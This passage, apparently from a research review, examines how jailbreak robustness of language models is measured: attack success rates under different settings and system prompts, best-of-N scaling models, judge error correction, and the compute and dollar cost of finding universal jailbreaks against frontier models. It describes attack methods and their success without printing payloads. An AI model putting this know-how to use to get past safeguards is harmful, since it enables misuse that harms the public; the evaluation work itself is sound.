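Someone could accurately report the same attack on Mistral-7B as succeeding 16%, 81% or 100% of the time. The 16% average approximates the success rate of an attacker who picks a combination of settings at random. The 81% figure is for an attacker who already knows which combination works best, and it is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose that combination using the same 100 requests they scored it on. The 100% figure is for an attacker who tries every combination, which allows 36 tries at each request instead of one, so some of the increase may come from repetition rather than from varying the settings. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to publish all three figures and list the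 settings they tried.

Small implementation details also affect success rates. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B several times, varying details such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model. A careful researcher might have made any of these choices, but the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, reduced it to 47%.

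Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the system prompt in more detail in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They used three attack methods to prepare jailbreaks against seven models in their default state. Then they sent the same jailbreaks to the same models with a system prompt that assigned one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of the system prompts concerned safety, and without a jailbreak the models still refused every harmful request.

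The personality sometimes changed the results greatly. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% in the default state to 58%, while another attack's rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher rate than the default. A small rise is unsurprising with five personalities to choose from, but the 56-point rise for Llama-2-7B was large. No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. A further test used 15 role descriptions that users had shared, and their effects ranged from a 10-point fall to a 50-point rise from the default rate of 14%.

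A robustness figure from the default state may therefore be far too high or too low for a company that deploys the model with its own system prompt. Two attackers can be compared only if both tests use the same system prompt, and to estimate the risk in a product, that prompt must be the one the product uses. Park and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to each personality, so even their highest rates could be lower than an adaptive attacker would achieve in the same state.

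### How success grows with the number of tries

The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker is allowed per goal. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting each reply from the target as one try, because every attack has to query the target and an evaluator can count the replies even when the model is closed. The paper compared 11 attack methods under the same budget and found that their ranking depended on the budget's size. After 5 tries per goal on Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, an attack in which another language model revises the attempts, achieved 60.5% of the goals, compared with 43.5% for simple random variation of the request. After 100 tries, random variation led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Some methods do much more work between tries, so attacks with the same budget can still differ in total work.

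The number of recorded tries can also overstate how many different tries were made. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that in some of their early runs, 100 tries at a goal amounted to one, because the attack sent the same text each time and the target answered without randomness. They recommend comparing the number of distinct replies with the number of tries, although a filter that blocks every attack with the same refusal will also produce identical replies.

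The simplest growth law assumes that every goal has the same chance *p* of falling on each try and that tries are independent. All *N* tries then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the success rate after *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* = 1%, the rate reaches about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400. In practice, *p* varies by goal, since a model may comply readily with one request and almost never with another. The attacker succeeds on the easy goals early and spends the remaining tries on the hard ones, so the average success rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

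Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by giving each goal its own *p* and assuming that these values follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The average value of *p* is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a small *a* puts many goals close to zero. The density at *p* is

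*p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) / *B*(*a*, *b*)

where *B*(*a*, *b*), the Beta function, is the area under the curve in the numerator and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the share of goals that survive *N* tries, multiply this density by (1 − *p*)^*N* and add up over all values of *p*. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − *p*) from *b* − 1 to *b* + *N* − 1, so the new area is *B*(*a*, *b* + *N*). The success rate after *N* tries is therefore

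ASR(*N*) = 1 − *B*(*a*, *b* + *N*) / *B*(*a*, *b*)

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 2.7, the average chance on a single try is 0.3/3, or 10%, but about 36% of the goals have a chance below 1%. The table compares this model with the simple formula at the same single-try rate.

| Tries per goal | Every goal has a 10% chance | Beta model, *a* = 0.3, *b* = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 39% |
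| 100 | above 99.9% | 68% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 84% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 92% |

For large *N*, the share of surviving goals is roughly a constant divided by *N*^*a*, which is a power law. With *a* = 0.3, ten times as many tries cut the surviving share about in half, from 32% after 100 tries to 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Two attacks with the same single-try rate but different values of *a* will diverge as the number of tries grows. An attack can also start with a lower success rate than another and overtake it, as random alteration of the request did against GPT-4.1-mini, where it had passed a trained attack model by the 15th try.

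Feng and colleagues tested whether a small experiment can predict the results of a large one. They made 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests, fitted the Beta distribution, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. They did this for three attack methods, two target models and two judges. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The worst was 82.5%, when the measured rate was 88.6%. The predictions started from the measured rate at 100 tries and took only *a* from the fit, which was usually more accurate than using both fitted numbers.

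A common alternative treats each goal's observed success rate as its true chance of success per try and applies the simple formula to each goal separately. Its average error was 12.04 points. If the first 100 tries at a goal all fail, this method predicts a zero chance of success however many more tries are made. Yet a goal with a true chance of 0.5% per try has about a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries.

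The Beta model can also estimate how many tries an attack needs to reach a given success rate. Using 200 tries per goal, Feng and colleagues estimated that one attack on Llama-3.1-8B would take 466 tries to reach a 95% success rate. The measured number was 484. Two other estimates were off by 12% and 19%.

Evaluators can calculate success rates for budgets smaller than the number of tries they made directly from their results, without a statistical model. If 3 of 100 recorded tries at a goal succeeded, a random 10 of those tries would include at least one success about 27% of the time. Averaging such figures over the goals gives the success rate for a budget of 10. A team that has made 100 tries at each goal can therefore publish the whole curve up to 100, and readers can look up the success rate for the budget they need.

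All of this assumes that one success is enough. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a goal only if all *k* tries succeed, and gives the expected rate as the average of *p*^*k* over the goals, which falls as *k* grows. In the Beta example above, ten tries per goal give a success rate of 39% if one success is enough and 0.1% if all ten must succeed. Requiring every try to succeed measures how reliable an attack is. If an attacker needs to cause a harm only once, the rate that requires one success is the relevant one, and a low rate when every try must succeed offers little reassurance.

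### Where the Beta model breaks down

The Beta model gives every goal a nonzero chance of success on each attempt, so it predicts that every goal will eventually be achieved. But some goals may be impossible for a particular attack. If a share *z* of the goals is impossible, the success rate cannot exceed 1 − *z*, however many attempts the attacker makes, and a model without this ceiling will overestimate success when the number of attempts is large.

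Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested attacks on defended models and many goals were still unachieved after 100 tries. They added a group of goals with zero chance of success to the Beta model, but it still fit poorly. For one defended model, it gave a success rate of 55.3% after 100 tries, but the measured rate was 67.0%. It predicted only 64.5% after 1,000 tries, less than the attack had already achieved with 100. The researchers attribute the poor fit to a split among the goals, because the attack achieved some on nearly every try but a long tail of others only rarely. They drew no conclusions about larger budgets.

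They had fitted their modified model with a different statistical method from the one Feng and colleagues used. Starting from the measured rate would at least have removed the error at 100 tries. Their data still show that a good fit on undefended models does not guarantee a good fit on a defended system. Checking the fit against the budget already tested is an easy precaution. More tries may still achieve a surviving goal, because no number of failures can show that its chance of success is exactly zero.

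Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenges the power law itself. Under a power law, the exponent that governs how quickly the number of surviving goals falls would settle at a fixed value. In tests with 400 harmful requests, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at 2 tries to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of leveling off. Biroli instead proposes a model in which the logarithm of each goal's chance of success roughly follows a normal curve. Extremely hard goals are rarer in this model than in the Beta model, so a persistent attacker gets further than a power law fitted to a small test would suggest.

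Biroli fitted both statistical models to results for at most 100 random alterations of each request on two small Qwen models, then extended the predictions to 10,000 alterations with one reply to each. The new model was fitted to 300 replies per alteration, so it used far more than 100 tries per request. Its estimate of the surviving share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's was off by factors of about 1.7 and almost 2. On the smaller Qwen model, the two statistical models were equally accurate up to about 300 alterations. An error of a factor of 2 may also matter little when the surviving share is small. If the true share is 2% and the prediction is 4%, the predicted success rate is off by only two points. The Beta model is therefore reasonable for extending a test tenfold, as Feng and colleagues did, but less so for extending it a hundredfold.

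A short list of goals can also distort the end of the curve. Once attacks have succeeded on every goal but the hardest, the curve reflects only that goal's chance of success and drops much faster than before. Other researchers had reported such an acceleration as a change in how attack success grows. In Biroli's data, the acceleration began later when the list was longer, which suggests that the list caused it, not the model.

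Both growth laws describe repeated random tries. They do not cover an attacker who learns from each failure, as the one that beat Data Sentinel did. Against such an attacker, a flat curve over the first 100 tries poorly predicts the results of the next 100.

### How a judge's errors distort the rate

Nguyen and colleagues scored an attack that translates requests into less common languages, using 50 requests on each of three models. The success rate was 96.0% under a keyword judge, which counts any reply without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% under a language-model judge that also rated how specific and convincing each reply was. The attack ranked first of eight under the keyword judge and last under the language-model judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

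Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of success, since avoiding a refusal and giving useful help are different things. An evaluator has to settle the definition before speaking of errors at all. After that, two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If the true success rate is *r*, the judge correctly marks *s* × *r* of all replies and wrongly marks *f* × (1 − *r*). The observed rate *q* is the sum of the two:

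*q* = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *r*

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

*r* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If the observed success rate is 5%, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected rate is 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. In a test with 1,000 replies, the judge would mark 50 as successes. About 26 replies would be real successes, of which the judge would catch 21 and miss 5. The other 29 replies it marked, more than half of the 50, would be false positives.

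The same judge understates high rates, because missed successes then outnumber false ones. An observed rate of 60% would correspond to a true rate of 74%. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 13%. The judge therefore understates the difference between a robust system and a weak one, because it makes the robust system look worse than it is and the weak system look better.

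*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) measures the error rates of six widely used automated judges on two sets of human-labeled replies, one of 400 and one of 330. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, did best on both sets. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the larger set and 95.2% on the smaller one, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Its sensitivity, calculated from Mu's figures, was about 91% and 92%.

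Accuracy alone can be misleading. JailbreakBench's judge, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, judged 85.5% of the replies in the smaller set correctly, but only 64.7% of the replies it marked as successes were real successes. The set contained 73 successes, so a judge that marked every reply as a failure would have been right 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply a false-positive rate of about 12% for JailbreakBench's judge. If the true success rate were 2% and the judges made errors at the same rates as on this set, the measured success rate would be about 6% with JADES and about 13% with JailbreakBench's judge.

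These error rates may not carry over to another test. The smaller set contains no outright refusals, which are probably the easiest failures to recognize and the most common replies from a robust model. Each set also comes from the developers of one of the six judges, and the people who labeled the larger set sometimes disagreed. Even if the replies in another test were similar, the estimates would be imprecise. The larger set contained only about 190 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for JADES's 5.8% runs from roughly 3% to 10%. Correcting an observed success rate of 5% with that range gives rates from about 2% down to below zero. A negative result means only that the false-positive rate was lower in the actual test than in the calibration. At low success rates, the formula is more useful for showing that a judge is too inaccurate than for correcting its result.

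Repeated tries amplify a judge's errors, because a single false success is enough to count the attacker's goal as achieved. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successes. If its mistakes are independent and the attacker makes 50 tries at each goal, the judge will report success on 39.5% of the goals even if no attack worked. The mistakes may be related, for example if the judge repeatedly misjudges one type of reply, so the real figure could be lower. An evaluator who counts the best of 50 tries should therefore check the judge on the complete procedure, including the choice of the best reply, and not only on single replies.

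Using the same judge for both sides of a comparison does not make the success rates comparable if the judge's errors depend on which system wrote the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors on the second system are more often false positives. In a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Errors can also depend on the attack. Attacks that confuse the target tend to produce garbled or invented answers, which some judges wrongly score as real help. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report a judge's error rates separately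 for each system and each attack method.

People can check the replies directly when few successes are reported, as Nasr and colleagues did. Biroli had people audit 500 replies without knowing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the replies that one judge marked as unsafe were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge. The audit also found harm in 3% of the replies that both judges passed. The judges marked only 4.4% and 0.3% of all replies as unsafe, respectively, so if the audited sample was typical, they missed more harmful replies than they caught. Checking only the reported successes would have removed the false ones but found none of these misses.

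A random sample of the apparent failures therefore needs human review as well. If evaluators also save every reply, the order of the attempts and the settings used, others can later rescore two old tests with the same judge and the same budget. Chouldechova and colleagues tried to do this for published studies, but the saved records were usually not detailed enough, so they had to rerun the experiments.

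## Measuring attacker effort in computing power and money

Attacks with the same attempt budget can take very different amounts of work. Computer security has long measured this work by a system's work factor, the effort it takes an attacker to break the system. A cipher with a 128-bit key, for example, has 2^128 possible keys, so an attacker who can only guess has no realistic chance of breaking it with any computer.

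An AI system's work factor is the lowest cost *c*(*a*) of finding and running any permitted attack *a* that achieves the attacker's goal. Evaluators can compare only the attacks they tried, so the lowest cost they find, like measured robustness, is an upper limit on the true value.

The choice of unit for attacker effort is less obvious than it is for ciphers. Expert time is one candidate. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. But one expert may achieve as much in an hour as another does in ten, and automated attacks use very little expert time. Two evaluations from 2026 instead measured effort in computer operations and dollars.

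### Counting the operations in an attack

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a pass through a model with *N* parameters and *L* tokens takes about 2 × *N* × *L* operations. A judge with 8 billion parameters uses about 16 trillion operations, or 16 TFLOPs, to read 1,000 tokens. The researchers chose this unit because it does not depend on the hardware, whereas the running time of the same attack can vary greatly between machines.

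They compared three attacks, each of which repeats a step until it succeeds or reaches the limit of 10 steps per request.

- JailBroken applies a ready-made template, picked at random. A step costs one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge.
- PAIR has a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, rewrite the request after each failure. A step costs the same as in JailBroken, plus the second model's work.
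- GCG, the automated search for text to append to a request, needs access to the target's parameters. At each step it computes a gradient and tests 128 candidate changes on the target. The researchers charge this as 131 passes through the target, plus the reply and the verdict.

A *risk-compute curve* plots the success rate so far against the average computing used per request so far, with one point for each number of steps. Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs, and of 100 requests, 30 succeed on the first step, 20 on the second and 10 on the third. All 100 requests go through the first step, 70 through the second and 50 through the third, so the average computing per request is 10, then 17, then 22 TFLOPs. The curve passes through 30% at 10 TFLOPs, 50% at 17 and 60% at 22.

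Two numbers summarize the curve. The first is the computing needed to reach 50% success, which is 17 TFLOPs in the example and infinite if the attack never reaches 50%. The second is average efficiency, the success an attacker gains per unit of computing. Dividing the area under the curve by the total computing gives the curve's average height, about 32% in the example. The published values are per TFLOP, so this height must be divided by the total again, which gives about 0.015 in the example.

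Average efficiency can distinguish between attacks that fall short of the 50% threshold. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% on one version of Tulu3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Both therefore had an infinite cost by the first measure, but PAIR was on average seven times as efficient as GCG.

### What raises the cost, and how much of it is the target's size

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with up to about 8 billion parameters on two standard sets of harmful requests, repeating each test with 10 random seeds. The table shows the TFLOPs needed to reach 50% success on the larger set, HarmBench, for seven of the models. The success rate after 10 steps is in brackets.

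| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
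| Tulu3 after training on example answers | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu3 after two further training stages | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The effort required for an attack rose 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest under GCG, but only 2.8-fold under JailBroken. The second set of requests gave nearly the same ratios, 19.8 and 2.7, although the two sets share some requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects well against attacks that require a lot of effort but poorly against those that require little.

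Much of the 20-fold rise can be explained simply by the target's size, because the formula includes the computation needed to run the target, and the largest Qwen2.5 model is about 15 times the size of the smallest. If all the computation grew in proportion to size, the same number of steps would take 15 times as much, and extra steps would account for a factor of only 20/15, or about 1.3.

The computing power the judge uses does not grow with the target, so the real factor is higher. If the judge accounted for half of the 20 TFLOPs on the smallest model, the same steps on the largest would take 10 × 15 + 10 = 160 TFLOPs, and extra steps would account for a factor of 400/160, or 2.5. Under JailBroken, the target only writes a reply, which takes roughly 0.25 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 4 on the largest. The judge accounts for nearly all the rest, so extra steps probably account for a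 factor of a little under 2.

This split is rough because the published figures are not quite consistent. The stated length of the judge's input implies at least 29 TFLOPs per verdict, more than the 8.2 reported for the whole JailBroken attack on the smallest model. Still, the difference in the extra steps the two attacks needed seems much smaller than the difference between 20 and 2.8. The larger model did resist GCG better, but the success rates after 10 steps already showed that.

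Including the cost of running the target model makes sense when estimating what an attacker must pay. But the resulting total is a misleading measure of how well safety training works, because a larger model also makes every ordinary reply more expensive. Dividing the cost of an attack by the cost of one ordinary reply from the same model would remove most of the effect of model size.

An attacker can also avoid the charge by preparing the attack on a small model. The researchers optimized GCG's added text on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried it on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attack succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of the other requests, and computing beyond the first few steps did not help.

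The work factor is the least compute needed for a successful attack, and JailBroken needed the least to reach 50% on every model in the table. By that standard, the extra safety training raised the compute needed to attack Qwen3 from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, or by about 16%. But the training made GCG more successful, perhaps because it used attacks in natural language and GCG produces odd strings of text. Tulu3's later training stages made the model more useful in other ways but halved the compute JailBroken needed. On the safety-trained Qwen3, the compute needed also varied about fivefold between categories of harm, and was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime.

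All these attacks took little computing power in absolute terms. GCG took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor to work through 200 requests, or at most about three minutes per request. Needing 20 times as much computing would hardly deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to any defense, and they stopped after 10 steps, so "never" in the table means "not within 10 steps."

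The judge's errors may have made some attacks look cheaper than they were. In a published example, PAIR reworded a request about illegal downloads until it asked for help with sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. The judge received only the reworded request and the reply, not the original goal.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Developers seldom publish the size of their commercial models, so for most of them evaluators cannot count operations but can measure what they spend on access. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used that spending to compare four flagship models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization. They looked for universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

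They began with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500 from techniques that tend to work. In both sets, the 23 techniques that can carry a harmful request on their own appeared about equally often.

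Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 goals would have been too expensive, so each attack had to pass three stages, separately for every model and domain:

1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 other goals.
3. Finally, it had to succeed on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72 goals. The researchers counted an attack that did so as a universal jailbreak.

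The first stage rejects few good attacks. An attack that succeeds on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing. The table shows how many attacks were universal in at least one domain, and the average cost of finding such an attack by random search.

| Model | Random attacks, of 1,000 | Expert attacks, of 500 | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
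| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert's set was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate how much expert guidance helped. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a 12-fold difference. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%, a 26-fold difference. The expert had not tuned the attacks to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

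The ten combinations of these two models and five domains ranked in nearly the same order by the expert's success rate as by the random search's, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new kinds. The design made this result likely, since both spread the same techniques over the same 23 starting points. The study also involved only one expert. Experts free to invent their own methods might have found different weaknesses.

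The judge's errors may have hidden some universal jailbreaks. In a check against 600 replies that people had labeled, the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, a measured success rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 98%, so an attack that worked on 90% of goals would usually measure below 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect attack would score only 67% on average. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a judge is most likely to miss borderline replies, and the strongest attacks should produce fewer of those. An older model, Grok 4.3, did have ten universal jailbreaks in biology.

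The random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though both models were weak in the other four domains. The judge's errors may be part of the reason. Another reason is that filters blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests on Grok 4.5, and at least 97% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, before the model wrote anything.

These results are from July 2026, and the developers have since released newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of them, but it reports the chance that safeguards fail within one attempt, not the cost. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Converting these percentages into dollars requires knowing what each attempt cost and how the chance grows with more attempts.

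### How the cost estimate works

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one.

Their imagined attacker goes through the attacks in random order. The attacker screens each one on 8 goals, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to a total of 103 goals. That is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that only just reaches 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one. The expected cost is

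cost = *p* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*n* / *w*) × *r*

Here *p* is the price of one try and *s* is the average chance that an attack passes the screen, so the square brackets contain the expected number of tries per attack. The pool contains *n* attacks, and *w* is the sum of their chances of passing both checks, so *n*/*w* is the expected number of attacks the attacker must go through. The last factor, *r*, adjusts for near-duplicates.

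Suppose each try costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the screen, the pool has 1,000 attacks, *w* is 20 and *r* is 1.5. The attacker needs 17.5 tries per attack on average and goes through 50 attacks, so the expected cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $66.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
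| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was over $14,200 in every domain.

The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on how it is measured. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, where the estimate for the first jailbreak is $206. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran the full check on every attack would pay $954. The ranking of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their estimate, so it is more trustworthy than any single price.

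The adjustment for near-duplicates is questionable. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do, so they raise the cost estimate. That is reasonable if the developer might fix the underlying weakness. But when an attacker searches a fixed pool at random, the expected number of attacks tried before the first success depends on how many attacks in the pool work, not on how similar they are. The adjustment therefore raises the estimate above the expected cost of the search that the formula describes.

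When no attack succeeds, *w* is close to zero and the formula gives an almost infinite cost. The researchers then replace *w* with 3, using a standard statistical rule. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to about 3 in 1,000 such attacks could still work, at 95% confidence. An attacker would then need at least 333 attacks on average to succeed, and the stated minimum cost is the cost of those attacks.

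This minimum depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks without success, the minimum would have doubled, even with the same safeguards. The published figure is also $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, with or without the screen, even though models differ in price and skipping the screen takes many more tries. It is therefore weak evidence about any one model's defenses and cannot be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

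### What the dollar figures leave out

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They cover payments for access to the models, but not the work of collecting 67 techniques, writing software to combine them, or building a judge, so someone starting from nothing would pay more. The prices also leave out the risk that a developer notices thousands of suspicious requests and closes the account. However, an attacker who asks an expert for help could spend much less than the random search cost. Timm and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a guide to relative difficulty, not as absolute prices.

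The average cost of a successful attack can also be misleading, because when many people try independently, some will spend far less. If 3 in 1,000 attacks work, an attacker needs 333 attempts on average but has about a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100. An attacker may also need help with only one kind of request, but a jailbreak that works on only a few goals would not count as universal in this test.

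All 1,500 attacks were static. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive search because running it across so many goals and models would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive search can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best.

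Once someone publishes an attack, others can reuse it for almost nothing. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so attackers could use it on the new model without paying to discover it. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would treat ease of deployment as a separate factor in grading jailbreaks. An evaluator could likewise report the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of reusing it.

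Dollar costs can also change even when the safeguards stay the same. If a developer halves the price of access, the estimated cost of a jailbreak halves. Operation counts avoid this problem, but they are less informative about what an attacker can afford.

### Why failing the test is conclusive and passing is not

FAR.AI included the same attacks in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date defenses, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues chose attacks that other developers' products already resist.

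A single universal jailbreak is enough to show that a model falls short, however representative the other attacks were. The judge's false positives could not plausibly have produced this result either. Even in the chemical domain, where they were most common, the judge counted 7.6% of failures as successes, far too few for a useless attack to reach 75%. The cost of finding the jailbreak also shows that someone with the same tools can break the model for about that much, and better attackers can only lower the figure.

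The finding applies only to the version that FAR.AI tested, and the developer may have fixed the weakness since. The researchers checked that replies were specific and relevant but didn't check that they were correct, so a failure shows that the safeguards let harmful answers through, though those answers might not have worked.

Passing requires a claim about attacks that nobody ran, and the announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health." The $14,200 minimum applies only to a random search through FAR.AI's own combinations, so other methods could cost less. The true work factor could be $50 if a simple trick outside the 67 techniques works.

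People have found jailbreaks for both models that passed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after a fix, and FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

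## Grading attackers by access, knowledge and capability

Two red teams can spend the same $5,000 and still differ greatly in strength if one can only type into a chat window and the other has its own copy of the model. Money and computing power measure only an attacker's effort. Strength also depends on access to the system, knowledge of the defense, and capability, which is skill at finding attacks.

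### Access and knowledge

Most tests of language models give the attacker one of three levels of access.

- With full internals, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a change of wording would affect the reply. GCG needs this level.
- With output scores, the attacker sees numbers as well as text, such as the probability of each word in the reply or a filter's confidence that a request is harmful.
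- With text-only access, the attacker sends text and reads the reply, as an ordinary user does.

Attackers with more access learn more from a failed attempt. Suppose a filter blocks any request that it rates above 50% likely to be harmful, and a new wording lowers the rating from 99% to 90%. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped and can build on it, while an attacker with text-only access gets the same refusal both times.

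In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they trained a language model to write prompt injections with text-only access. Strong defenses blocked most of its attempts, so it had few successes to learn from, and the standard training method stopped exploring before it found good strategies. Their modified method got past leading defenses on 13 benchmarks. But *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that PISmith and a similar attacker found no successful attacks against frontier models, so they had nothing to learn from. An evaluator who ran only PISmith against such a model would measure a 0% success rate, mainly because the attacker's training had failed.

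*Claudini* (2026) shows what an attacker can do with full access to a model's internals. Claude, Anthropic's model, developed attack algorithms by repeated experiment. They outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although Claude mostly recombined known ideas. The paper argues that every new defense should withstand attacks at least this strong. An outsider cannot run such algorithms directly on a closed model, but can prepare an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one. GCG attacks transferred poorly in tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, but *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trained an attacker to write prompt injections, found that its attacks worked across model families.

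Full access to a model's internals does not guarantee a strong test. A tester who has it but uses a poor method can do worse than a skilled person who can only chat with the model. Nasr and colleagues, for example, found that gradient-based attacks, which require access to the internals, are unreliable for text.

Knowledge of the defense is separate from access. An attacker may be unaware of a defense, know its general design from a published paper, know details such as the filter's training data and threshold, or know its secrets, such as a hidden phrase. A stranger with text-only access may have read the design, while a contractor with the main model's parameters may not know about the separate filter in front of it. Knowing the design of the MELON defense made attacks on it more successful without any change in access. An evaluator should therefore state both the attacker's access and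 the attacker's knowledge.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, rates attacker strength with a single score called attack potential. Evaluators calculate it by adding up points for five factors, as set out in the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

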